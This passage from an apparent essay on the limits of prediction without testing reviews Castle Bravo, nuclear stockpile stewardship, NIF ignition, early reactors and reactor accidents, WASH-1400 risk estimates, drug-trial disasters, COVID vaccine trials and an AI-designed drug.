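Eight years after LA-602, the same community of physicists got a different calculation badly wrong. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives the planned yield as 6 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that the designers had underestimated how much the bomb's lithium fuel would add to the explosion. Lithium comes in two forms, and they had treated one of them as almost inert, but it also contributed through a reaction that their calculation had left out.

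Bravo succeeded as a performance test because it proved the new fuel and revealed the designers' mistake. But it also exposed people to harm that nobody had planned to test for. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The unexpected yield only partly explains this exposure. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017) records far more fallout than scientists had predicted, and with the wind as it was, even a 6-megaton ground-level explosion would probably have contaminated some of the islands.

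Predicted yields could also be too high. Later in the same series, a device that its designers expected to yield about a megaton produced about a tenth of that.

An error as large as Bravo's would wipe out a safety factor of 1.6. The atmospheric calculation is still much more trustworthy than the Bravo estimate, because Bravo's designers were making their best estimate, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were looking for an upper limit. If Bravo's designers had done the same, they would have assumed that all of the lithium reacted and cleared a much larger area. But assuming the worst about every known reaction does not protect against one that nobody has thought of. The best reassurance that no such reaction would ignite the atmosphere came later, when weapons designers found how hard it is to start a large fusion reaction even on purpose.

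### Keeping weapons without exploding them

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since September 23, 1992. By then it had carried out more than 1,000 tests, about half of the world's total. Since 1996 the directors of its three weapons laboratories have certified every year, without new tests, that the arsenal works, according to Goodman and Mallin, two former US officials writing in *The Foreign Service Journal*.

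The laboratories rely on computer simulation and "subcritical" experiments, in which ordinary explosives shock a piece of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Science News' *Calls to restart nuclear weapons tests stir dismay and debate among scientists* describes the site, a network of tunnels nearly 300 meters beneath the Nevada desert, where a machine X-rays the plutonium as it moves. Physicists use the results to check their simulations.

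In some ways, laboratory experiments are better science than the old tests were. Raymond Jeanloz, a geophysicist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News that full tests were expensive one-off events meant mainly to reassure everyone that the weapon worked. Laboratories can repeat a small experiment with slight changes and deliberately make it fail to find its limit. During the testing era, nobody fully understood how much energy passed from a weapon's first stage to its second. Designers could accept an adjustable number in their equations because a test would show whether the weapon worked. Once the tests stopped, they had to determine its actual value.

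But much of what physicists know about the weapons still comes from the old explosive tests. The laboratories compare their subcritical results with data from tests before 1992, as ExchangeMonitor (2025) notes. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters, according to TribLive, that physicists simulate the conditions behind the old measurements, then calculate what a change in design would do. The simulations are therefore most reliable for weapons that closely resemble those already tested. A former deputy head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the laboratories, points out in Just Security's *Trump's Nuclear Testing Remark Was a Signal — Not a Strategy* that the United States is developing a new warhead, the W93, without any explosive tests. However, the designers are basing its nuclear components on designs proven in earlier explosions.

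The weapons are also changing. The United States has made few plutonium cores since 1989. As plutonium decays, it damages its own crystal structure and may fill with tiny helium bubbles. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, told Science News that nobody quite knows how the damaged metal will behave in an explosion. New cores avoid this problem, but no core made with the updated manufacturing process has been used in a nuclear test. Hecker strongly disagrees with people who think computers can answer all such questions. The physicist Michael Frankel and colleagues argued in 2021 that present methods will not be enough forever, because past tests so often gave higher or lower yields than predicted. Marvin Adams, who oversaw the weapons programs at NNSA until early 2025, replies that scientists have always found better ways to answer these questions than going back to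 nuclear testing.

### A prediction that was ten years early

The National Ignition Facility at Livermore shows how simulations can be wrong when they are used beyond the data they were based on. Its 192 laser beams heat and crush a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen fuel, partly so that physicists can study fusion without exploding weapons. When Livermore completed the machine in 2009, its simulations predicted that the lasers could deliver enough energy for ignition, meaning that the fusion would release more energy than the lasers put in. Managers planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012.

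By that date the best shots had released a few thousand joules, from laser pulses of well over a million joules. The simulations had matched experiments well on Nova, an earlier laser that delivered only a few percent as much energy. At the new facility the capsules collapsed less evenly than predicted, and shell material mixed into the fuel and cooled it. Even the few-hundred-atom-thick plastic film that held the capsule in place disturbed the collapse more than expected.

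Livermore spent the next decade changing the capsules and the laser pulses and trying again. A shot in August 2021 released 1.3 million joules, but several attempts to repeat it gave at most about half as much. On December 5, 2022, the lasers delivered 2.05 million joules and the fusion released 3.15 million. Before that shot, a model that combined simulations with the results of earlier experiments had put the chance of ignition at 74%.

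The basic theory was right that ignition was possible, but it took ten years of experiments at the laser facility to find out how to achieve it. Weapons simulations are more reliable as long as the weapons are similar to ones that have already been detonated. Weapons that differ more could also require long experimentation, even if the basic theory is right.

### The argument over new tests

At the end of October 2025, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He gave the simplest argument for testing, that without it "you don't really know how they're gonna work" (quoted in McKenzie 2025, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*). Vice President JD Vance also said that weapons sometimes need testing (quoted in Schneider 2025, *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear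 Testing*). Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon explained that the plans did not include nuclear explosions, only tests of the other parts of a weapon.

The dispute continued into 2026, but it was more about rival states than about the reliability of the weapons. In February the United States accused China of conducting a small nuclear test in June 2020. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech on the nuclear test ban treaty, Daryl Kimball argues that the seismic data are inconclusive. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw maintains that suspected Chinese tests justify preparing to resume explosive testing, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. In May, Wright said that explosive testing was unnecessary, though the president could still order it, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wright* (2026). In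 November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia promised to discuss nuclear risks but announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Hecker thinks a test could answer some real scientific questions but still opposes one, because other countries would follow and would learn more from testing than the United States would. China, for example, has carried out only 45 tests. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in nuclear policy, makes the same argument in Scientific American's *Resuming U.S. Nuclear Tests Is Reckless and Dangerous, One Expert Says* (2025). The argument is a good reason for American restraint, but it also implies that explosions still provide knowledge that is hard to get any other way, since China would have little to gain from another test if computers and laboratory experiments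 could fully replace it.

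## Nuclear power: predicted accidents and actual ones

A nuclear reactor uses the same chain reaction as a bomb but has to hold it steady for decades. In 1942 physicists confirmed in an afternoon that a reactor would work. Finding out how often reactors have serious accidents is much harder, because such accidents are rare and too harmful to cause on purpose. Engineers therefore tried to calculate the rate, and the world's reactors have now run long enough to allow a rough check of those calculations.

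### Chicago Pile-1

When a nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of nuclei they split. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reactor is "critical" and the reaction continues at a constant rate. If k is above 1, the reaction grows. Some neutrons don't split a nucleus because impurities absorb them or they escape through the surface. A large pile of uranium loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface than a small one. Enrico Fermi's group could therefore build piles too small to sustain a reaction, measure how neutrons spread through them, and calculate k for an infinitely large pile of the same materials.

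The first of these piles, at Columbia University in 1941, gave a k of 0.87, so a pile of that design could not have sustained a reaction at any size. Its uranium sat in metal cans that absorbed neutrons, and leaving out the cans raised k to 0.918. Purer uranium and purer graphite, which slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily, then raised k above 1. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account, gives values from 1.03 to 1.07 for the materials in the final pile, Chicago Pile-1. The physicists built thirty small piles before that one, according to the Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), and none could run out of control because they could not sustain a reaction.

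The group also took measurements as the final pile grew, layer by layer, under the stands of a Chicago football stadium. They tracked R²/A, where A is the neutron activity at the center and R is the effective radius of the pile. If k for an infinite pile were exactly 1, A would rise in proportion to R², and the ratio would stay constant. Because k was higher, A rose faster and the ratio fell, reaching zero at the critical size. The ratio was 390 after 15 layers and 149 after 36, an average drop of about 11.5 per layer. At that rate, it would reach zero near the 49th layer, but this estimate was rough because the materials varied between layers. Fermi's later calculation put the critical point between the 56th and 57th layers, and the crew stopped after the 57th.

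The original plan called for a taller pile, but the finished one became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required, because experiments with small piles had given values of k that were slightly too low. Although this meant the pile performed better than predicted, the error was in the dangerous direction, since a crew that trusted the plan and took no measurements might have kept stacking past the critical point. Fermi's crew kept neutron-absorbing cadmium strips in the pile as it neared that point and removed them once a day to take a reading.

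Fermi could approach the critical point slowly because of a fortunate fact about uranium. With every absorber removed, the finished pile had a k of about 1.0006. The number of generations of neutrons it needed to double its power was therefore

n = ln(2) ÷ 0.0006 ≈ 1,155

About 0.65% of the neutrons come from the fragments of split nuclei, on average some 13 seconds after fission. These delayed neutrons stretched the average neutron generation in graphite from about a thousandth of a second to nearly a tenth, and the time for the power to double from just over a second to more than a minute and a half. With a control rod one centimeter beyond the critical position, doubling took about four hours.

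On December 2, 1942, Fermi had a colleague pull out the last control rod in steps. He correctly predicted where the neutron count would level off after each one. After the final step the count kept climbing, as he had predicted, and he shut the pile down after 28 minutes, when its power was about half a watt.

Delayed neutrons no longer protect a reactor if k exceeds 1 by more than about 0.65%. The reaction can then grow without them, and the power may double in thousandths of a second, too fast for any operator to react. Engineers call this state "prompt critical".

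### Reactors destroyed on purpose and by accident

Argonne National Laboratory, the successor to Fermi's Chicago laboratory, built a small reactor called BORAX-I in the Idaho desert in 1953 to see what would happen beyond that point. Water slowed its neutrons, as graphite had in Chicago. When the water boiled, it slowed fewer of them and the reaction faded. The experimenters repeatedly set off sudden power surges, and the reactor shut itself down safely. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Boiling Water Reactor No. 1*, they then decided to find its limit, and on July 22, 1954, they deliberately destroyed it by forcing out a control rod.

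Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* (2024) describes a reactor experiment that was expected to melt a few fuel plates. Some people had even talked of using dynamite to give the official guests a show in case the reactor fizzled. Instead, most of the core, the part that holds the fuel, melted and the reactor exploded. One of the control rods was flying through the air, the operator reported when the laboratory's director told him to put them back in.

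Boiling could not stop the surge in time because heat takes a few milliseconds to pass from the fuel to the water. In later tests at the same site, surges in which the power took 8 milliseconds or more to grow by a factor of 2.7 caused little damage beyond bending the fuel plates. In the final BORAX-I test, the power grew by that factor in 2.6 milliseconds. The change from slight damage to an explosion came somewhere between 8 and 2.6 milliseconds, but the milder tests had not shown at what point.

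The next accident, at Experimental Breeder Reactor I, also in Idaho, was unplanned. The reactor had been the first to generate useful electricity, in 1951, but its power sometimes rose in a way its designers could not explain. In November 1955 they stopped the flow of coolant to study the problem. The power climbed quickly, an operator used the slow control rods instead of the emergency shutdown, and nearly half the core melted. Engineers found that the thin fuel rods had bowed inward as they warmed, bringing the fuel closer together. They braced the rods in the next core, and the problem went away.

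In January 1961 three servicemen were reassembling parts of SL-1, a small Army reactor at the same site. One of them had to lift the central control rod about 4 inches, but he raised it about 20, and nobody knows why. The reactor went prompt critical, steam threw its vessel some nine feet into the air, and all three men died. More than six years earlier, BORAX-I had shown what the sudden removal of a rod could do to a small water-cooled reactor, and Argonne had designed both reactors. The requirement that a reactor stay shut down even with its most powerful rod fully out became a firm rule only after the deaths.

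### Estimating accidents nobody has seen

By then companies were building much larger reactors near cities, where nobody could test one to destruction. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, had estimated that a major accident might kill 3,400 people. Experts guessed that the chance of one was about one in a million per reactor per year. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the historian of the agency that later took over regulation, describes attempts to improve on that guess. One estimate in the 1960s allowed for a major accident every 500 years of operation, while another gave chances as low as one in ten quadrillion. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at one in 400 trillion, which an AEC adviser considered "nonsense".

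For a while the AEC could avoid the question, because a strong containment building was supposed to hold the radioactive material however an accident began. The political scientists Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse later saw this as a way of making errors survivable. But in 1966 experts realized that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the building. The AEC then had to argue that a meltdown was very unlikely, and it needed an estimate of the probability.

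Operating experience was too limited to provide a good estimate of meltdown risk. By 1975, US commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). None had melted its fuel, but by the rule of three this showed only that the risk was below about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. To support the guess of one in a million, the industry would have needed three million reactor-years without a meltdown.

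Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a three-year attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents using the failure rates of pumps, valves and people, for which records did exist. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, presented the results. Engineers call its method probabilistic risk assessment. An "event tree" starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A "fault tree" traces the combinations of smaller failures that would disable one of those systems.

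Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and that two emergency pumps each fail to start one time in 50. If either pump is enough and they fail independently, both fail one time in 2,500. The chance of a meltdown from this cause is then

1/1,000 × 1/2,500 = 1 in 2.5 million per year

Now suppose both pumps send their water through one valve, and a maintenance worker leaves it shut one time in 200. The chance of losing emergency cooling rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0054, and the chance of a meltdown rises to about 1 in 185,000. The shared valve accounts for more than 90% of the risk, and an analyst who forgot it would underestimate that risk by a factor of more than 13.

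WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The AEC had expected the study to confirm a figure of one in a million, so the result shocked even Rasmussen. The main danger came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once, rather than the huge pipe breaks that had worried regulators. WASH-1400 acknowledged that it could not prove it had included every kind of accident. Critics attacked its data and its comparisons with other risks, such as meteorites, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator, partly disowned it.

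### Checking the estimate against the record

By the end of 2021 the world's power reactors had run for more than 19,000 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000 per year, that should have produced about one core melt. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten accidents that damaged a core, treating the three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 as one:

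10 ÷ 19,000 ≈ 1 in 1,900 reactor-years

This is about ten times the predicted rate, but the comparison is unfair because WASH-1400 covered only the kinds of reactors cooled by ordinary water that were then common in the United States. Chernobyl's reactor used graphite to slow its neutrons, and its physics was very different. Fermi 1, which partly melted near Detroit in 1966, used liquid sodium for cooling, and the reactors damaged at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 used gas. Some of these accidents also involved much less melting than others.

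Ordinary water-cooled reactors account for roughly 15,000 of the 19,000 reactor-years, so WASH-1400 predicts 0.75 core melts among them. They have had two such accidents, Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima. If the predicted rate were correct, the chance of at least two would be about one in six, so the record is only weak evidence against that rate. But four cores melted in those two accidents, and at the predicted rate the chance of four or more independent melts would be less than 1 in 100. The three melts at Fukushima were far from independent, since one tsunami knocked out the power for all three reactors, but people living near a plant with several reactors have good reason to care about such shared failures.

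Estimates also vary with which reactors and accidents are counted and how accidents are measured. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers calculated one meltdown in about 4,600 reactor-years by counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Windscale, a British reactor that caught fire in 1957 and made plutonium for weapons, not electricity. *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison published in the journal Nuclear Technology, added the US Navy's reactors to the civilian ones and concluded that the predicted rate could not be too low. Naval reactors are smaller, however, and have different crews and duties. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* measures accidents by their cost and estimates a 50% chance of one at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

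Pooling different reactors mixes different risks, but separating them leaves too few accidents to measure any one risk well.

The record of ordinary water-cooled reactors suggests that WASH-1400 underestimated accident risk by a factor of perhaps three to five, though its estimate could have been about right.

### Three Mile Island

Early on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, but its fuel kept producing heat from radioactive decay. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Cooling water escaped as steam, but a misleading gauge led the operators to believe the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency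 cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactive material escaped.

In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there also misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. Their reactor was at only 9% power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, before the core suffered any damage. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned his managers that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and asked for new instructions to operators. The company had still not sent them thirteen months later.

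WASH-1400 had also pointed to small leaks and human error, and Wellock credits it with identifying weaknesses that led to the accident. So there had been warnings from both calculation and experience. People had seen the failure, survived it and traced its cause, but the operators who needed the lesson never received it. After the accident, US utilities founded an institute to collect and share reports of such incidents.

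### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, happened during a test of a safety measure. If a Soviet plant lost outside power, its diesel generators needed about a minute to start powering the cooling pumps. Engineers wanted to know whether the turbine could power the pumps until then as it slowed down. Earlier attempts had failed because the voltage dropped too soon, so they adjusted the electrical equipment and tried again. They treated this as a test of the turbine and gave little thought to how it might affect the reactor.

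The Chernobyl reactor had two dangerous features. Its graphite slowed the neutrons and its water mainly absorbed them, so boiling strengthened the reaction rather than weakening it as in BORAX-I. The control rods also had graphite sections at their lower ends. When a fully raised rod moved down, the graphite first displaced water at the bottom of the core, which briefly increased the reaction there.

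Both features were partly known beforehand. An accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad in 1975 had damaged fuel and shown how unstable the design could be. In 1983 physicists starting up a reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, measured the effect of the rods directly. The designers told other plants about the effect and proposed changes, but they assumed the conditions in which it mattered would never arise. The changes had not reached Chernobyl by 1986.

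The test created those conditions. The power fell far below the planned level, and the operators raised nearly all the control rods to bring it partway back. They went ahead at 200 megawatts of heat, although the plan called for at least 700. As the turbine slowed, the pumps slowed too, and more of the water boiled. When an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods started down together, the power surged within seconds, and the reactor exploded. Soviet engineers then modified the rods and the fuel in their other reactors of this type, which they could have done after the measurements at Ignalina.

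### How a new design gets approved

US regulators do not require a full-size trial of every new kind of reactor. Their rule, 10 CFR 50.43(e) (reproduced by CustomsMobile), offers two routes. Under the first, a company must show that each safety feature works, through analysis, test programs, experience or a combination of these. It must also show that the features do not interfere with one another. It needs enough data to check its computer models across normal operation, sudden changes and specified accidents, so it cannot rely on calculations that have not been compared with measurements.

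The second route is to test a prototype plant over a similar range of conditions. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines a prototype as a plant similar to the final design in all features and size, possibly with extra safety equipment to protect staff and the public during the tests. NuScale took the first route, testing its cooling system in a one-third-scale model with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. The NRC certified its design in 2023, although nobody had built the reactor.

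The Trump administration wants companies to build sooner. An executive order of May 2025 set a goal of three test reactors reaching criticality by July 4, 2026, authorized by the Department of Energy instead of the NRC. Four met the deadline. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 came first, on June 4, followed by reactors from Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics. Valar's site in Utah had been empty nine months before its reactor started. Oklo's reactor in Texas became the fifth to reach criticality, in August, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026).

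The first four milestones were "zero-power" tests, which produce almost no heat, much like Fermi's reactor running at half a watt. New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* explains that such a test checks the physics models, the core layout and the control rods, and doesn't need flowing coolant. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that the Mark-0 test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely", but this claims too much because a zero-power test can't reveal problems caused by heat. The fuel rods in Experimental Breeder Reactor I bowed only when they heated up, and the core at Three Mile Island melted from decay heat, which fuel produces very little of until it has run at power.

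Valar itself was more careful about the distinction, saying that "Criticality proves the physics; power operations prove the engineering" (POWER, *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical*). The company had run 26 subcritical tests on an earlier core in November 2025, and by June it had begun raising the power of the Utah reactor. Its founder, Isaiah Taylor, told Deseret News (2026) that nobody can design the perfect reactor on paper and that companies will find it through "hardware iteration". KSAT's *Energy Department says advanced nuclear reactor first to reach critical milestone* (2026) reports that Antares expects to produce electricity by late 2027, but also reports doubts about whether such small reactors will be safe or affordable.

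In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed letting companies cite these government-authorized tests when they apply for commercial licenses. Speaking of designs that the government had tested thoroughly, Jeremy Bowen, who directs the NRC's office for advanced reactors, said, "We're going to build on that work, not repeat it" (*NRC Unveils Plans to Streamline Reactor Reviews with DOE/DOW Data*). But a zero-power run provides data on how a reactor starts and almost none on the sudden changes and accidents that 50.43(e) also covers.

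## Drugs and vaccines: why human trials remain

More than nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, although researchers have usually studied each one for years in laboratories and animals. Nobody can yet calculate what a new molecule will do in a human body, so companies have to test it in people. This makes medicine the skeptics' best example of a field in which intelligence alone may not speed up progress much.

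### How trials became law

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, and the company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavor, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. Ballentine (1981) points out in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that a few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger. Selling an untested drug was legal, so the government could seize the product only because an "elixir" should contain alcohol and this one did not. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

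A 1938 law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. They did not have to show that it worked, and they could start selling if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within 60 days.

The next disaster involved thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market because the company's safety evidence was mostly anecdotal. But the company had already sent the drug to about 1,200 American doctors to try on their patients. Some 20,000 people took it, and the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links the drug to the births of 17 deformed infants in the United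 States. Many of the doctors kept no proper records, so this large real-world trial produced almost no useful evidence.

Congress responded to this safety failure in 1962 by requiring FDA approval before sale and proof, from well-controlled studies, that a drug works. The FDA also had to review the drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety grounds alone. By 1984 it had judged about 3,400 products and found roughly 1,050 of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of these for decades without noticing, because many patients recover anyway and a doctor can't see what would have happened without the drug. A controlled trial is therefore a better test of whether a drug works than years of ordinary use.

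### The phases and how many drugs survive them

In Phase 1, researchers usually give rising doses of a drug to a few dozen healthy volunteers to find out how much people can tolerate. In Phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to look for signs of benefit and choose a dose. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. They assign these patients to groups at random so that the groups differ only by chance, and where possible neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which treatment. After approval, companies and regulators keep watching for side effects.

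*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) covers nearly 11,000 development programs from 2014 to 2023, counting each pairing of a drug and a disease as one program. The success rates were 47.3% in phase 1, 28.0% in phase 2, 55.0% in phase 3 and 91.8% at the regulator's final review. At these rates, of 1,000 programs that start phase 1, about 473 reach phase 2, 132 reach phase 3, 73 go to the regulator and 67 win approval.

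The overall rate of 6.7% is down from 10.4% in a comparable analysis published in 2014. Some of this decline may be healthy, because companies increasingly look for signs of benefit in phase 1 and drop weak drugs before paying for larger trials. But success in phase 3 has fallen too.

Most drugs that fail in later human trials fail because they don't work well enough. Richard Harrison's 2016 tally in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* covered drugs that failed in phases 2 and 3 between 2013 and 2015. Among those with a known reason, 52% failed for lack of efficacy and 24% because they were unsafe. Companies dropped most of the rest for business reasons. The share of unsafe drugs would be higher if laboratory and animal tests had not already removed many toxic ones.

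### TGN1412

A 2006 trial in London, in which six volunteers received the antibody TGN1412, showed the limits of those earlier tests. TGN1412 activated T cells, which help direct the immune system, by binding to a protein on their surface called CD28. Its developer, the German company TeGenero, hoped to treat autoimmune disease and a form of leukemia. Monkeys had tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. The company started the volunteers on 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose.

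On March 13, 2006, six healthy young men received the drug and two received salt water. In *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), the doctors who took over the men's care, report that all six given the drug had a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, one after 21 days in intensive care.

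The staff started the infusions ten minutes apart, but the first symptoms took about an hour to appear. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that they gave the last man his dose when the first was already ill. A gap of two hours would probably have limited the injuries to one person.

*Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the outer part of CD28, where the antibody attaches, was identical in humans and the 25 monkeys checked. The relevant difference was in the cells that carry CD28. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* explains that one type of human T cell, which develops after infections, keeps its CD28, whereas the same cells in macaques lose it. Laboratory rodents live in such clean conditions that they don't develop these cells at all.

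Ordinary tests on human blood cells had given no warning either. Researchers later found that the antibody set off the reaction in a dish only when they presented it in certain ways, such as fixed to a plastic surface. Those experiments suggested that the volunteers had received close to the dose with the greatest effect on the immune system. It took six years to work out why the earlier tests had failed, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*.

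TeGenero had correctly determined that the drug would bind to the same target in monkeys and people, but did not know it also needed to check which cells carried the target. Regulators responded by advising companies to space out the first doses of risky drugs and to start from the smallest dose likely to have any effect, rather than a fraction of the largest dose that animals tolerate. A Russian company later restarted human trials of the same antibody at a thousandth of the London dose, without another such reaction.

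### What a clean trial leaves open

Attarwala describes a pilot study that gave fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, to 43 patients for two or four weeks and at first found no sign of liver damage. By the rule of three, that puts the rate of such damage below about 7%. In the thirteenth week of a longer trial, one patient's liver failed. The researchers stopped the drug at once, but the damage had already begun in others. Seven of the 15 patients developed severe liver damage. Five died, and the other two survived only with transplants. The pilot's 7% ceiling held only for treatment of up to four weeks, so it could not show how risky a longer course would be.

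The painkiller Vioxx was tested on many more people before the FDA approved it in May 1999. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, typically for a few months. If none of them had a particular side effect, the rule of three would put its rate below 3/5,000, or about 1 in 1,700. About 20 million Americans later took Vioxx, so a side effect at that rate could have injured 12,000 of them without appearing once in the trials.

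The actual harm was harder to find, because Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks, which many people have anyway. Any large trial will include some heart attacks, so researchers can't treat a single case as evidence of harm and have to compare rates. In 2000 Merck, the manufacturer, published a trial of about 8,000 patients, half of whom took Vioxx and half naproxen, an older painkiller. The final count was 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether this was true.

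A later trial did have a placebo group, because Merck was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients per year on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 3,400 patient-years in each group, and this trial had slightly fewer. It included only about 2,600 people, half as many as had taken Vioxx before approval, but it followed them for up to three years. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

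### Two days to design, eleven months to test

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 11, 2020. Two days later, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of a vaccine. The vaccine used messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike on the virus's surface. The first volunteer received it on March 16, a trial with 30,000 people began on July 27, and the FDA authorized emergency use on December 18. Of the 340 days between design and authorization, 277 came after the first human dose.

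The design was so quick partly because researchers had already done much of the work on related viruses. They had learned, for example, how to hold the spike in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize. Moderna did not have to change its design, and the large trial found 11 cases of COVID-19 among vaccinated people and 185 in a placebo group of the same size.

Nobody could have been sure in January which designs would work, so the 277 days of trials were not wasted. The German company CureVac also made a messenger RNA vaccine, with the same kind of stabilized spike as Moderna's. In a large trial in 2021 it showed only 48% protection, compared with 94% for Moderna's, and CureVac abandoned the vaccine. CureVac's vaccine was tested against newer variants of the virus, and its RNA lacked a chemical modification that Moderna's contained. Merck dropped two vaccine candidates after weak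 phase 1 results.

Even 30,000 volunteers were too few to reveal every harm. About 15,000 of them received the vaccine, enough to rule out only side effects more common than about 1 in 5,000. After authorization, doctors found that it sometimes caused inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, at a rate of very roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 after the second dose. The vaccine was still well worth giving to most people in a pandemic. Regulators adjusted their advice for young men as the reports came in, so the rollout was in effect a staged release with very large stages.

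### Drugs designed with AI

Rentosertib is probably the best test so far of whether AI changes this pattern. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and to design the drug. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the developers' own account, reports that it took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to naming a drug candidate. The usual time is three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. After a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy volunteers, the company ran a phase 2a trial in China and published the results in 2025.

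That trial randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, and the side effects included some liver damage and diarrhea. It also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports an average gain of 98.4 milliliters on the highest daily dose and a loss of 20.3 milliliters on placebo. Doctors consider a change of about 80 milliliters large enough to matter to patients.

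The result is promising, but each group had only 17 or 18 people. The published 95% confidence intervals ran from 10.9 to 185.9 milliliters for the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. A rough calculation from these gives a difference of 119 milliliters, with an interval from about −11 to 248, so chance could explain the difference. Only a larger and longer trial can show whether rentosertib works.

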